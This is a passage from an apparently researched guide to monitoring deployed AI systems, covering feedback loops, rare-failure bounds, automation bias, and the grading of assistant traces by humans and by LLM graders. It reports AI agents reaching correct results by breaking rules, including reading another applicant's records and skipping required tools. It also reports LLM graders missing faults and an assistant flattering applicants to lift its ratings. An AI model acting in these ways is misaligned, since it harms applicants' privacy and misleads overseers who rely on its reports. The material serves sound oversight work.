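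A model can be stable without being useful. For example, a lender's model could be stable because the lender's high interest rates cause the defaults that the model predicts. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the original theory leaves out the case where no system is deployed, so it can't be used to describe whether deployment did any good. The paper discusses the alternative of predicting what the outcome would be without the system. For the hospital, that prediction would be the 50% figure, which it needs to decide whom to follow up.

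With selective labels, retraining can entrench an error without causing any oscillation that would reveal it. Suppose the employer retrains its ranking model on last year's results and, lacking better labels, counts everyone it rejected as unsuitable. Then only 12 of the 1,000 applicants with career breaks (1.2%) count as suitable, compared with 1,188 of the 19,000 others (6.3%), although the true share is 15% in both groups. These labels give strong statistical support for ranking applicants with career breaks even lower, and next year's records will seem to confirm that ranking. Leaving out the rejected applicants avoids the false labels, but *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls that naive too, since the model determines who is in the remaining data. Gower-Winter and Krempl cite two similar findings. Adam and colleagues showed that heavy reliance on a model raises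 its false positive rate if it is later trained on cases it made predictions for, and Liley and colleagues showed that naive updating can make a model worse.

### Monitoring a model that changes care

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues examined what a hospital could do about this in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (2023). In their example, which is also a readmission model, clinicians see a patient's predicted risk and either schedule an appointment five days after discharge or plan no follow-up. If clinicians tend to follow up high-risk patients, the observed precision of warnings is too low, and the observed share of correct all-clears is too high.

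The researchers compared three things a hospital might monitor:

- whether precision and the share of correct all-clears stay above fixed limits on average
- whether both stay above limits in each of several patient groups
- whether predicted risks are more extreme than the true risks in any group

The first two use weights to correct for the treatment decisions. If a certain kind of patient had a one-in-five chance of going without follow-up, each patient of that kind who went without it counts five times. The hospital knows these chances exactly if it assigns follow-up partly at random. Otherwise it has to estimate them in a preliminary study and assume that clinicians did not act on relevant information missing from the records. It also needs some high-risk patients to go without follow-up, and fewer of them do when the model is more accurate, because clinicians trust it.

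Feng and colleagues tested each criterion with randomised and with ordinary data, using versions of the CUSUM chart. They simulated patients one at a time and, in twelve variants, worsened the model's fit after patient 500. The charts had a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients. A naive chart that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest to raise an alarm when risk changed for the whole population, but largely because measured precision had already dropped when the model went live. In other variants it was among the slowest. Checking for overconfident predictions was consistently the most powerful of the corrected methods, although it doesn't produce a figure that a hospital manager would recognise.

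Randomising sped up detection when risk changed among patients with follow-up, but slowed it down when risk changed among patients without follow-up. It made little difference to the overconfidence check, so the researchers consider it reasonable to run that check on ordinary data in this case. All of these results come from simulated patients, and the version that uses ordinary data works only if the records contain the clinicians' reasons.

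### Changing a few decisions in order to learn

A deployer can also create the missing evidence by making some of its decisions at random. The employer could draw 180 of the 18,000 rejected applications at random, 1% of them, and forward them to recruiters without marking them. If recruiters find 18 of the 180 suitable, the system's sensitivity lies between about 30% and 51%, with 95% confidence. If they find four, it lies between about 54% and 88%. These ranges are wide, but they separate the two cases that looked identical on the dashboard, and recruiters would read fewer than four extra applications a week. Rereading rejected applications without forwarding anyone is less disruptive, but the employer then doesn't learn how those applicants do in an interview or in the job.

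The random draw also helps with retraining, because each of the 180 can represent 100 rejected applicants. But only about ten of the 180 will have career breaks, and one or two of those will be suitable. The employer would need several years of draws, or a larger share of applicants with career breaks in each draw, to correct how it ranks them.

A lottery is arguably a poor way to choose whom to interview. If recruiters can read only 2,000 applications, 180 better-ranked people lose their places, and many of them would have been suitable. The employer can avoid this if recruiters have time to read the random applications in addition to the 2,000. It can also defend the lottery on the grounds that it doesn't yet know how well the ranking identifies suitable applicants, and that the lottery gives some people a chance they would not otherwise have had. This defence works for hiring, where a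 mistaken invitation wastes only an hour or two, but it would not justify releasing randomly chosen defendants whom judges consider dangerous.

Article 26 of the AI Act has no rule on random selection, but it requires deployers to follow the instructions for use. If these prescribe a cut-off, the employer should agree the share selected at random with the provider. The employer would also be sensible to mention the random selection when telling applicants about the system. Giving every rejected applicant an equal chance is easier to reconcile with equality law than giving extra chances to a chosen group. A public authority that must give reasons for each refusal may find random selection harder to defend.

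Withholding alerts in a hospital is more serious. If the hospital in the table suppressed 20 of its 200 warnings at random, and those patients got no follow-up, about ten of them would return instead of four. The six extra readmissions would yield only an estimate of the untreated risk that could easily be off by 20 percentage points. Doctors who know that follow-up works could hardly agree to this, and it may count as medical research that needs ethical approval and the patients' consent. Withholding follow-up is easier to justify if nobody knows yet whether it helps, or if there are only 100 appointments for 200 flagged patients. With too few appointments, some patients have to go without anyway, and a draw among those with similar risks is at least as fair as first come, first served.

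A deployer may want to know beforehand whether predictions change outcomes at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl propose assigning predictions at random before training a model and comparing the outcomes of the two groups. In their simplest setting, where the effect is the same for everyone, the number of cases needed in each group is

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

where a and b are the outcome rates in the two groups and 3.84 is the usual 5% limit of the chi-squared test. For return rates of 50% and 20%, N is about 20. For 50% and 45%, it is about 770. At these numbers the test detects a real effect only about half the time, so a hospital that wanted an 80% chance would need roughly twice as many patients. Small effects can therefore stay undetected in exactly the settings where experiments are hardest to justify, as the researchers acknowledge.

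A gentler design withholds the AI's advice in randomly chosen cases and leaves every decision to a person. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used it in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge received a risk assessment in a randomly chosen half of bail hearings. It can be used even where the law requires a human decision. Some outcomes are still missing, but they cancel out when the two groups are compared. The employer could send 1,000 randomly chosen applications through the ranking and have recruiters sort another 1,000 by hand, with 100 interviews from each group. Suppose 60 of the first 100 interviewees prove suitable and 50 of the second. If each group of 1,000 contains S suitable people, the ranking route makes 40 wrong invitations and misses S − 60 people, for a total of S − 20 errors. The manual route makes 50 + (S − 50) errors,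 which is S. The ranking route therefore makes 20 fewer errors whatever S is, though the employer would need larger groups to rule out chance. The employer would still not know the sensitivity of either route, because that depends on S.

In Dane County, the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 70% of the 943 cases where the judge did not see the assessment and 76% of the 948 where the judge did. Seeing the assessment did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The researchers could also put limits on how well the assessment would have done by itself. It tended to do worse than the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail for people who would not have offended. D'Amour notes that using cases from both halves of such a trial gives narrower limits than the method Lakkaraju and her colleagues had suggested, which compares a system with only the most lenient decision-maker.

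Deployers can have people record their own judgement before they see the system's output, without denying anyone anything. Recruiters would note whether they would invite an applicant before they see the rank. At a minute each, this takes about 33 hours a year for the 2,000 forwarded applications. It keeps the rank from influencing the judgement that the employer uses as ground truth, and it shows how often recruiters change their minds after seeing the rank. Recruiters in a hurry may enter anything to make the rank appear, so the employer should still hide it throughout for a few randomly chosen applications. In the hospital, a clinician's own risk estimate, recorded before the warning appears, would help to explain later why some flagged patients got no appointment. But clinicians will still treat the patients who seem to be at risk, and recruiters will still read only the applications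 that the system forwards.

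## Rare failures, small groups and events that never enter the logs

An employer that checks its system's output against correct answers can still miss a rare failure. Suppose the ranking system occasionally confuses two applicants with the same name and ranks one of them using the other's CV. If recruiters check 3,000 applications and find no mix-ups, the true rate could still be one in 1,000, or 20 mix-ups a year.

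### What a clean record rules out

If every application has the same probability p of a mix-up, independently of the others, the chance that n applications contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The result, known as the rule of three, is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Drug companies use it to state how common a side effect might be when no trial participant had it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups, such as one age group.

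| Applications checked without finding a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3,000 applications | 0.1% |
| The 2,000 that the employer forwards in a year | 0.15% |
| All 300 applicants from one small group | 1% |
| A random 180 of the 18,000 rejected | 1.7% |
| The 40 that a small firm forwards in a year | 7% |

The small firm would need 75 years to process 3,000 applications without a mix-up. The larger employer reaches that number in 18 months, but only for forwarded applications. It found no mix-ups in its sample of 180 rejections, but there could still be about 300 among the full 18,000.

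These bounds assume that the checkers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly anyone looked before accepting a report of zero events. If recruiters notice only half of the mix-ups, 3,000 clean applications rule out rates above one in 500, not one in 1,000. A dashboard should therefore show an upper bound rather than a bare zero. *SignalCount* (2026) describes a service that estimates how many records in a large collection meet a criterion. When its sample contains none, an interface can show "fewer than" an upper bound.

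How reassuring a clean record is also depends on which failure rates are being compared. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates this for tests in which people try to provoke harmful answers from a model. If the failure rate is either one in 1,000 or half that, a clean result on 520 prompts is 77% as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it barely helps to distinguish them. If the rate is either 1% or 0.5%, 458 clean prompts shift the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of ten.

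For very rare failures, Kaur recommends tests that better distinguish bad systems from acceptable ones, rather than larger tests. If a test provokes the failure in 90% of attempts on a bad system and 10% on an acceptable one, a single attempt without a failure gives about as much evidence as 4,400 ordinary prompts at the one-in-1,000 rate. The employer can do the same with its own records. If 40 of its applicants share a name with someone else, it will learn more about mix-ups by checking those 40 than by checking 3,000 at random.

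That only works for a failure somebody has thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a way to bound the chance that the next input triggers a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. Testers draw inputs at random, record the failures, and stop once the bound falls below their chosen limit. The bound has to depend on the failures found so far. Without assumptions about the inputs, any bound fixed in advance would be 100%, because there could always be many rare kinds of failure that testing hasn't yet found.

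### Pooling, and cases that share a cause

If a failure affects one application in 10,000, an employer with 1,000 applications a year will see no cases in about nine years out of ten. If fifty such employers pool their records, they will have 50,000 applications a year and can expect about five failures, with less than a 1% chance of none. Pooling also makes the failure easier to recognise, because an employer that sees one mix-up may blame a clerk, while five similar reports from different employers suggest a fault in the software.

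However, all of this arithmetic assumes independent cases. Applications for the same vacancy share a job description, a form and often a recruiter, so they tend to go wrong together. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of cases in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same cluster. If the 3,000 clean applications come from 100 vacancies with 30 applicants each, and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 3.9. The 3,000 are then worth about 770 independent applications, and the upper bound rises from one in 1,000 to roughly one in 250. The correction can be much smaller. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, estimated a design effect of 1.25 when they planned an experiment on how people review AI suggestions, so they needed a quarter more participants than independent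 answers would have required.

Sometimes whether a failure can happen depends on something all the cases share. If a mix-up can happen only under a certain software setting, and all fifty employers have that setting switched off, their 50,000 clean applications provide almost no evidence about what will happen at an employer that switches it on. The count also has to start again for a new version of the model.

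### How large a gap between groups the employer could detect

Suppose 300 of the year's 20,000 applicants belong to one ethnic minority, and the employer wants to know whether the system treats them worse than the other 19,700. A test's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and a power of 80%, the smallest detectable gap is roughly

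gap ≈ 2.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the rate among the other applicants and n is the number of cases in the small group. (The 2.8 is 1.96 for the false-alarm limit plus 0.84 for the power.) The large group hardly matters, because its rate is already known quite precisely. The table uses somewhat more exact calculations.

| What the employer compares | Cases in the small group | Rate among the others | Rate in the small group that a year's data would reliably reveal |
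|---|---|---|---|
| CVs that the software misreads | 300 | 5% | About 9% or more |
| Applicants forwarded to recruiters | 300 | 10% | About 5.5% or less |
| Suitable applicants whom the system misses | 15 | 20% | About 54% or more |

The last row has only 15 cases because one applicant in twenty is suitable, as in the earlier example. The system would have to miss more than half of the minority's suitable applicants before the employer could be reasonably sure of noticing within a year. Even that assumes recruiters had read all the applications, but in practice the employer doesn't know whether most of the people it rejects were suitable.

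The employer can calculate the forwarding rate without knowing the correct answers, but it isn't sensitive enough either. If the system forwarded 8% of the minority and 10% of everyone else, it would be exactly at the limit of the American 80% rule. A year's data would reveal that difference less than one time in five. To detect it reliably, the employer would need about 1,700 applicants from the minority, which would take nearly six years, and the ranking model would probably have changed by then. So a result of "no significant difference" for a group of 300 is very weak evidence of equal treatment. It would be more honest to report the confidence interval, which shows how large a gap the data can't rule out.

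### Groups that the employer cannot identify

The calculation also assumes that the employer knows who the 300 are. Most employers do not record ethnic origin, and data protection law treats it as a special category of personal data that they may process only in limited cases. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 extended a legal basis for bias detection to deployers, which the AI Act had originally given only to providers of high-risk systems. According to a recital, harmful biases can also result from what deployers do.

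The resulting Article 4a covers only biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Besides meeting the conditions already described (strict necessity, no adequate alternative data, and deletion afterwards), the deployer must:

- limit re-use of the data technically and protect them with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation
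- give access only to authorised people bound by confidentiality, and document that access
- keep the data from other parties altogether
- record why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data could not achieve the aim

The employer can probably rely on this already. Article 4a is in a chapter of the Act that is in force, and it also covers deployers of other AI systems, so it should not matter that the high-risk rules apply only from December 2027. But the employer may first have to try synthetic data, such as pairs of invented CVs that differ only in the name. These would test whether the ranking reacts to names, but not whether it disadvantages the minority through schools, addresses or gaps in employment.

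The ban on access by other parties makes it harder to monitor small groups, for which pooling data would help most. Employers cannot share their applicants' ethnic data with each other or with the provider. They could perhaps exchange totals, such as the number of minority applicants and the number forwarded, if nobody can trace them back to individuals.

Even with a legal basis for asking, applicants may decline to answer. If only half of the 300 answer, the smallest detectable gap grows by about 40%, and people who fear discrimination may be the least willing to answer. Software can instead guess ethnic origin from names, but its errors shrink the measured gap. If a third of the people it assigns to the minority do not belong to it, a true gap of six percentage points will look like four. The guesses may also count as special category data.

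Some disadvantaged groups are not protected by law or recorded on any form. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that large language models consistently prefer CVs they wrote themselves to CVs written by people, even when the content is equally good. They put this bias at 67% to 82% across major models. If an employer's ranking system uses such a model, applicants who write their own CVs may lose out to those who used the same model to write theirs. The employer has no record of which applicants wrote their own CVs, and would not think to calculate error rates for them unless it already knew about the problem.

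### People and harms outside the record

The employer's log begins when somebody submits an application and ends when a recruiter enters a decision. A good deal can happen before, after and alongside it:

- **People who never apply.** Some may hear that software does the sorting and decide not to bother. If the number of minority applicants falls from 300 to 200 and the system forwards a tenth of them in both years, the chart of forwarding rates will not move.
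- **People filtered out earlier.** An advertisement may reach mostly younger readers, or a question on the form may turn away anyone without a driving licence before the ranking system sees them.
- **People who give up.** If the form doesn't work with a screen reader, blind applicants may abandon it halfway. The web server may have a trace of their visits, but the ranking log will not.
- **Harm that appears later or elsewhere.** A rejected applicant may stay unemployed for months, or another department may use the ranking scores to choose people for a training scheme.
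- **Work in other tools.** A recruiter may paste CVs into a chatbot that the employer has not approved and follow its summary. The log will attribute the decision to the recruiter, and an investigator may then blame the ranking.

The people who never reach the employer are probably the most serious omission, because no later check of the employer's own cases can include them. The American care-management algorithm had the same kind of gap. A patient who never sees a doctor generates no bill, so the treatment that Black patients missed appeared in the cost data as good health. Obermeyer and his colleagues found the error only because they also had records of the patients' illnesses.

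Early drug approvals treated a lack of observed harm in small trials as evidence of safety, and Kaur names thalidomide among the failures that followed. The drug injured the unborn children of women who took it, so even a complete record of the women's own health would not have shown the main damage.

An organisation can find some of these events by watching people work and talking to those affected. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners have repeatedly asked for guidance on such field studies.

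### Whether anyone really reviewed the case

A recruiter's approval does enter the log, but it may not mean that the recruiter considered the case. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act names this bias and requires high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to remain aware of it.

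Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied it in CV screening. They recruited 575 people in the United States, of whom 528 provided usable data, and analysed 1,526 screening tasks for 16 occupations. In each task, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates for an interview. Two of the candidates were White, two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth was clearly unqualified. The researchers checked beforehand that the other four CVs were of similar quality. Participants first chose without AI advice, and then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or completely biased.

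Since participants had to pick three people, they normally chose one or two White candidates. The table shows estimates from the researchers' statistical model of how often they chose two White candidates for high-status jobs.

| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
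| Completely biased towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Completely biased against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the software's hiring recommendations were moderately biased, participants' choices matched that bias almost exactly, whichever group it favoured. In some conditions, even participants who called the recommendations poor shifted their choices towards them. Hiring experience made no significant difference. An employer that logged these choices would have a record of a human decision for every candidate, but those decisions would be nearly as biased as the software.

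Because the four CVs in this experiment were equally good, participants lost nothing by following the advice, and using it to break a tie is not foolish. They were also online volunteers with no real vacancy to fill. But close calls between similar applicants are common in recruitment, and in those cases a biased recommendation can influence who is hired without leading to a bad hire that anyone would notice.

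*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of plainly wrong AI advice. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. About 70% of participants in each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

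Experience only partly protects people against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

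Other studies find much less deference. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimate before they saw the AI's. They then abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice in only 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, and corrected a mistake of their own in 29. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the US military academy with the general public, and both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice. On a real recruitment platform, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters produced lists of candidates that were fairer to women and men than the AI's own lists, and more so when they deliberated longer. So an employer has to measure whether its recruiters are rubber-stamping the AI's ranking, rather than assume either way.

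### Which measures of review are informative

The obvious measure is the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject. Suppose the employer's system also recommends whether to invite each forwarded applicant, and 20 of its 200 recommendations are wrong. The table compares three recruiters on two measures from Beck and colleagues' experiment. Undercorrection is the share of wrong recommendations a reviewer accepts, and overcorrection is the share of correct ones a reviewer rejects.

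| Recruiter | Override rate | Undercorrection | Overcorrection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully and rejects the 20 wrong recommendations | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Rejects every tenth recommendation without reading | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Approves everything | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The log of approvals contains only the override rate, which is the same for the best recruiter and for one who reads nothing.

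Time spent on each case is not much better. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a screen whether they judged it correctly or not. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers found that people who spent longer on the whole task did somewhat better, so time may be a rough signal. A recruiter who approves 40 applications in two minutes has not read them, but one who takes an hour may have been doing something else for part of it.

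To calculate undercorrection, the employer needs recommendations that it knows to be wrong. It can plant some for invented applicants, so that no real person suffers. The planted errors should vary in difficulty. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits but only 31% of those that required understanding the task's rules, so an employer that planted only obvious mistakes would overestimate how many errors its recruiters catch. It should also tell recruiters that such tests take place, and in many countries it would have to involve their representatives, since the tests monitor staff as well as software.

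*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several further measures, including having reviewers make their own judgement before they see the recommendation and auditing a sample of the cases where they agreed with it. For the audit, a second recruiter could reread 50 approved applications without seeing the rank or the first decision. The book also suggests requiring reviewers to give a reason when they agree as well as when they disagree. Many forms require a reason only when a reviewer overrides the system, which makes approval easier. Beck and colleagues found that people made fewer corrections when they had to supply the right figure each time they called a suggestion wrong.

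Changing what reviewers see may help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors, again with errors planted in three of six cases. One group also saw the AI's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on scores from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9.

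Rare errors also limit these checks. A recruiter who catches all 20 errors planted in a year could still be missing about one in seven errors of the same kind, by the rule of three.

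## Systems that write text or take actions, and models that the provider changes

The employer has to know the right answer to plant an error in a CV ranking. When a system writes text or takes actions, there may be many right answers. Suppose the software company adds an assistant to its product, and the assistant runs on a large language model that a third company hosts. The assistant has one conversation with each of the 20,000 applicants, in which it answers questions, looks up records and books or moves interviews. It can word a good reply in many ways, so the employer can't check replies against a single reference answer. It can also reach a good reply by taking a step it should not have taken.

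### What a trace records

A trace is a record of the steps between a request and its result. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), which examines tests of AI systems that write text or take actions, describes a trace as a sequence of tool calls, the changes they cause, and replies. A tool call is a request from the model to other software. For example, when an applicant asks to move her interview, the model might send a request to a calendar.

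| Step | What the trace records | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The applicant asks to move her interview from Tuesday to Thursday | Nothing |
| 2 | The assistant searches for her name and finds two applications | Nothing |
| 3 | It opens the first, which belongs to someone else | It reads a stranger's data |
| 4 | It opens the second, which is hers | Nothing |
| 5 | It cancels the Tuesday interview | It has not checked whether Thursday is free |
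| 6 | It books Thursday at 10:00 | Nothing |
| 7 | It tells her that the interview is now on Thursday at 10:00 | Nothing |

The applicant gets what she wanted and the calendar is correct, so a check of the reply or the calendar would find no fault. But if Thursday had been full, she would have had no interview. Naveed and colleagues list other problems that a final reply can hide, including endless loops, unnecessary tool calls and partly completed tasks.

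According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026), live systems typically log requests, outputs, retrieved documents, tool calls, delays and errors. Many also collect feedback, such as ratings, or indirect signs of satisfaction, such as how heavily users edit a text. The employer also needs the version identifiers, as it does for the ranking.

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a correct end result that a system reaches by breaking rules. In its tests, about 27% of GPT-5's successes were corrupt. For a model from Mistral, the share was 76% on retail tasks and 78% on airline tasks. The Mistral model ranked above Kimi-K2-Thinking on results alone, but below it once corrupt successes were excluded.

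These shares include some mild faults, because a success counted as corrupt if it failed any one of six measures. *Willful Disobedience* (2026), which examined traces with perfect scores for their results, shows how much faults can vary. The most common violation, with 449 of 723 instances, was sending the user a message and calling a tool at the same time. In 11 instances, the model did a sum itself instead of using the required calculator. The first probably harms nobody, but the second could easily give a customer a wrong total. The deployer therefore has to decide which violations matter before counting them.

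### A written standard for grading

A rubric is a written list of questions for judging an output. It replaces the single correct answer that the employer doesn't have. For the assistant, it might look like this:

| Question | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Did the assistant open only this applicant's records? | Software compares the application numbers in the trace |
| Did it confirm the new time before cancelling the old one? | Software checks the order of the tool calls |
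| Do its statements about the job agree with the employer's documents? | A grader reads the conversation and the documents |
| Did it answer the question that the applicant asked? | A grader reads the conversation |
| Did it avoid promising or hinting at a job offer? | A grader reads the conversation |

The employer could count a conversation as faulty if the answer to any question is no. It should automate as many of the questions as possible, because software is cheap and applies the same rule every time. The questions left to human graders need examples of borderline cases. For instance, two graders may well disagree about whether "we look forward to meeting you" hints at a job offer. If two recruiters independently grade the same 100 conversations, their disagreements will show which questions need clearer wording.

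### Grading by a second language model

Recruiters would need about 1,700 hours to grade 20,000 conversations at five minutes each. Many organisations therefore have a second language model do the grading. The process has four steps.

1. **Sampling.** The employer draws conversations at random, say 2,000 a year. It can also send suspicious ones to the grader, such as those with many tool calls, but must leave these out when it estimates the overall fault rate.
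2. **Prompt.** The grader receives the rubric, the trace and any documents needed to check the facts. *AJ-Bench* (2026) prints such a prompt, which tells the model to act as an impartial judge, look for errors in the steps, explain its reasoning and end with a verdict in a fixed format. That prompt only asks in general terms whether the system completed its task. A grader that received nothing more specific might well approve the conversation in the table above.
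3. **Score.** Software reads the verdict and records the conversation as faulty or not. Because a model can give different verdicts on the same text, the employer may want several. In *AgentLTL* (2026), researchers asked the grader five times and took the majority verdict.
4. **Calibration.** People grade some of the same conversations without seeing the model's verdicts. The employer can then calculate the grader's sensitivity, the share of faulty conversations that it flags, and its specificity, the share of good conversations that it leaves unflagged.

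Calibration assumes that the human verdicts are correct. If the recruiters overlook the same faults as the grader, the grader will seem more accurate than it is.

### Correcting for the grader's errors

The share of conversations that the grader flags is not the share that are faulty. The flagged conversations are the faults it catches plus the good conversations it flags by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

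Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models used as graders.

Suppose the grader flags 5% of the sample, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97. The estimated true rate is

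(0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.77 ≈ 2.6%

or about half the observed rate. Of the 2,000 conversations, about 52 are faulty, and the grader flags 42 of them. It also flags 58 of the 1,948 good ones, so more than half of its 100 flags are false alarms. This grader overstates the fault rate whenever the true rate is below 13% and understates it when the true rate is higher.

The correction depends heavily on the grader's specificity. The estimate would be 1.3% if specificity were 0.96 and 3.8% if it were 0.98. To measure specificity to within a percentage point, the employer needs more than a thousand conversations that people have judged to be good. If the grader flagged only 2% of the sample, the formula would give a negative rate, which would suggest either an unlucky sample or a wrong value for specificity.

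The employer might do better without the grader here. Suppose recruiters grade 400 random conversations and find ten faulty. If the employer uses these verdicts only to calibrate the grader, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0% to 5%. If it uses the recruiters' count directly, the interval narrows to about 1% to 4%. Having the model grade all 20,000 conversations would barely narrow the first interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the calibration. Lee and colleagues work out when a calibrated grader gives a better estimate than the same number of human verdicts used alone. The grader must be highly accurate, and it has the best chance when about half of the outputs are faulty. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another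 benchmark.

The grader is much more useful for finding individual faults. If it graded the whole year's conversations, it would flag 1,000, and recruiters who read those would find about 415 faulty ones. In 1,000 chosen at random, they would find about 26. But the grader would miss about 100 faulty conversations.

A calibration can also go out of date. If the assistant's model changed and the grader's specificity fell to 0.95 on the new style of reply, the old correction would give a fault rate of 5.1% even though the true rate was still 2.6%. Fiedler (2026) examined this problem in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using sensitivity plus specificity minus one, the denominator of the formula. This is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. For the same grader on biology questions, it was 0.38 with answers from one model and 0.09 with answers from another. Using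 one calibration for both models could make the worse one look better, with apparently high confidence. The employer should therefore recalibrate the grader whenever the assistant's model changes, which is possible only if the employer knows about the change.

### How reliable graders have been

A sensitivity of 0.80 would be good compared with what some studies have measured. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper on graders of systems that carry out transactions for customers, cites a 2025 study by Jain and colleagues in which graders recognised fewer than a quarter of bad outputs. The paper argues that organisations should correct their reported quality figures for the grader's miss rate, not just state the miss rate alongside them.

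A grader's accuracy can depend heavily on what it is shown. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, simulated a support desk and planted faults in correct runs. Four kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged. A grader that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the clean runs just as often because their text was identical. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every fault of these kinds and none of 100 clean runs. Planted faults in a simulated support desk are probably easier to spot than real ones. The experiment still suggests that the employer's grader needs the trace, and that its detection rate is hard to interpret without its false alarm rate.

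Raw agreement can be just as misleading. In *AgentLTL*, a rule-based check and a grader with access to the trace both assessed whether the trace supported each of 1,917 answers. They agreed on 77.6% of the answers. The grader marked 6.4% as supported, and the rules marked 20.9%. Random marking at those rates would produce about 75% agreement, so Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.09. This doesn't show which of the two was right, and the grader was applying a stricter standard.

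*BabelJudge* (2026) describes mistakes graders make when comparing two traces. Graders may prefer the longer trace even if its extra steps add nothing, or miss that a model called a tool that doesn't exist or passed a wrong value to a real one. In the employer's case, a wrong value could be the application number of another applicant with the same name.

Adding more graders helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten graders, based on five freely available models, choose the better of two replies. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21. The design effect, which also applies to applications for the same vacancy, gives the number of independent graders they are worth:

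10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Stronger models made fewer errors but shared more of them. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right in 91% to 93% of cases. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent graders would. At that correlation, if two graders are each wrong in 8% of cases, then when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time. By the same formula, the three were worth only 1.4 independent graders.

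The earlier *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accurate models share more errors, as do models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found that strong models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company, so changing supplier may not help much. Mixing strong and weak models gave more independent evidence, but the mixed group's majority vote was slightly less accurate than the three strong models' vote (91.5% compared with 93.3%). Using a different kind of grader may not help either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised model built to make decisions.

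The employer should therefore treat three graders' approval of a conversation as little more than one approval. It would probably learn more by having a recruiter read the conversation or by using software to check it against a rule.

### What users like, and the GPT-4o update

User ratings cost nothing to collect, but most people don't leave one, and those who do can only judge what they see. The applicant who moved her interview to Thursday would give a good rating because she doesn't know that the assistant opened a stranger's file. People also like good news, so if the assistant tells every applicant that their chances are excellent, its ratings may rise while its answers get worse.

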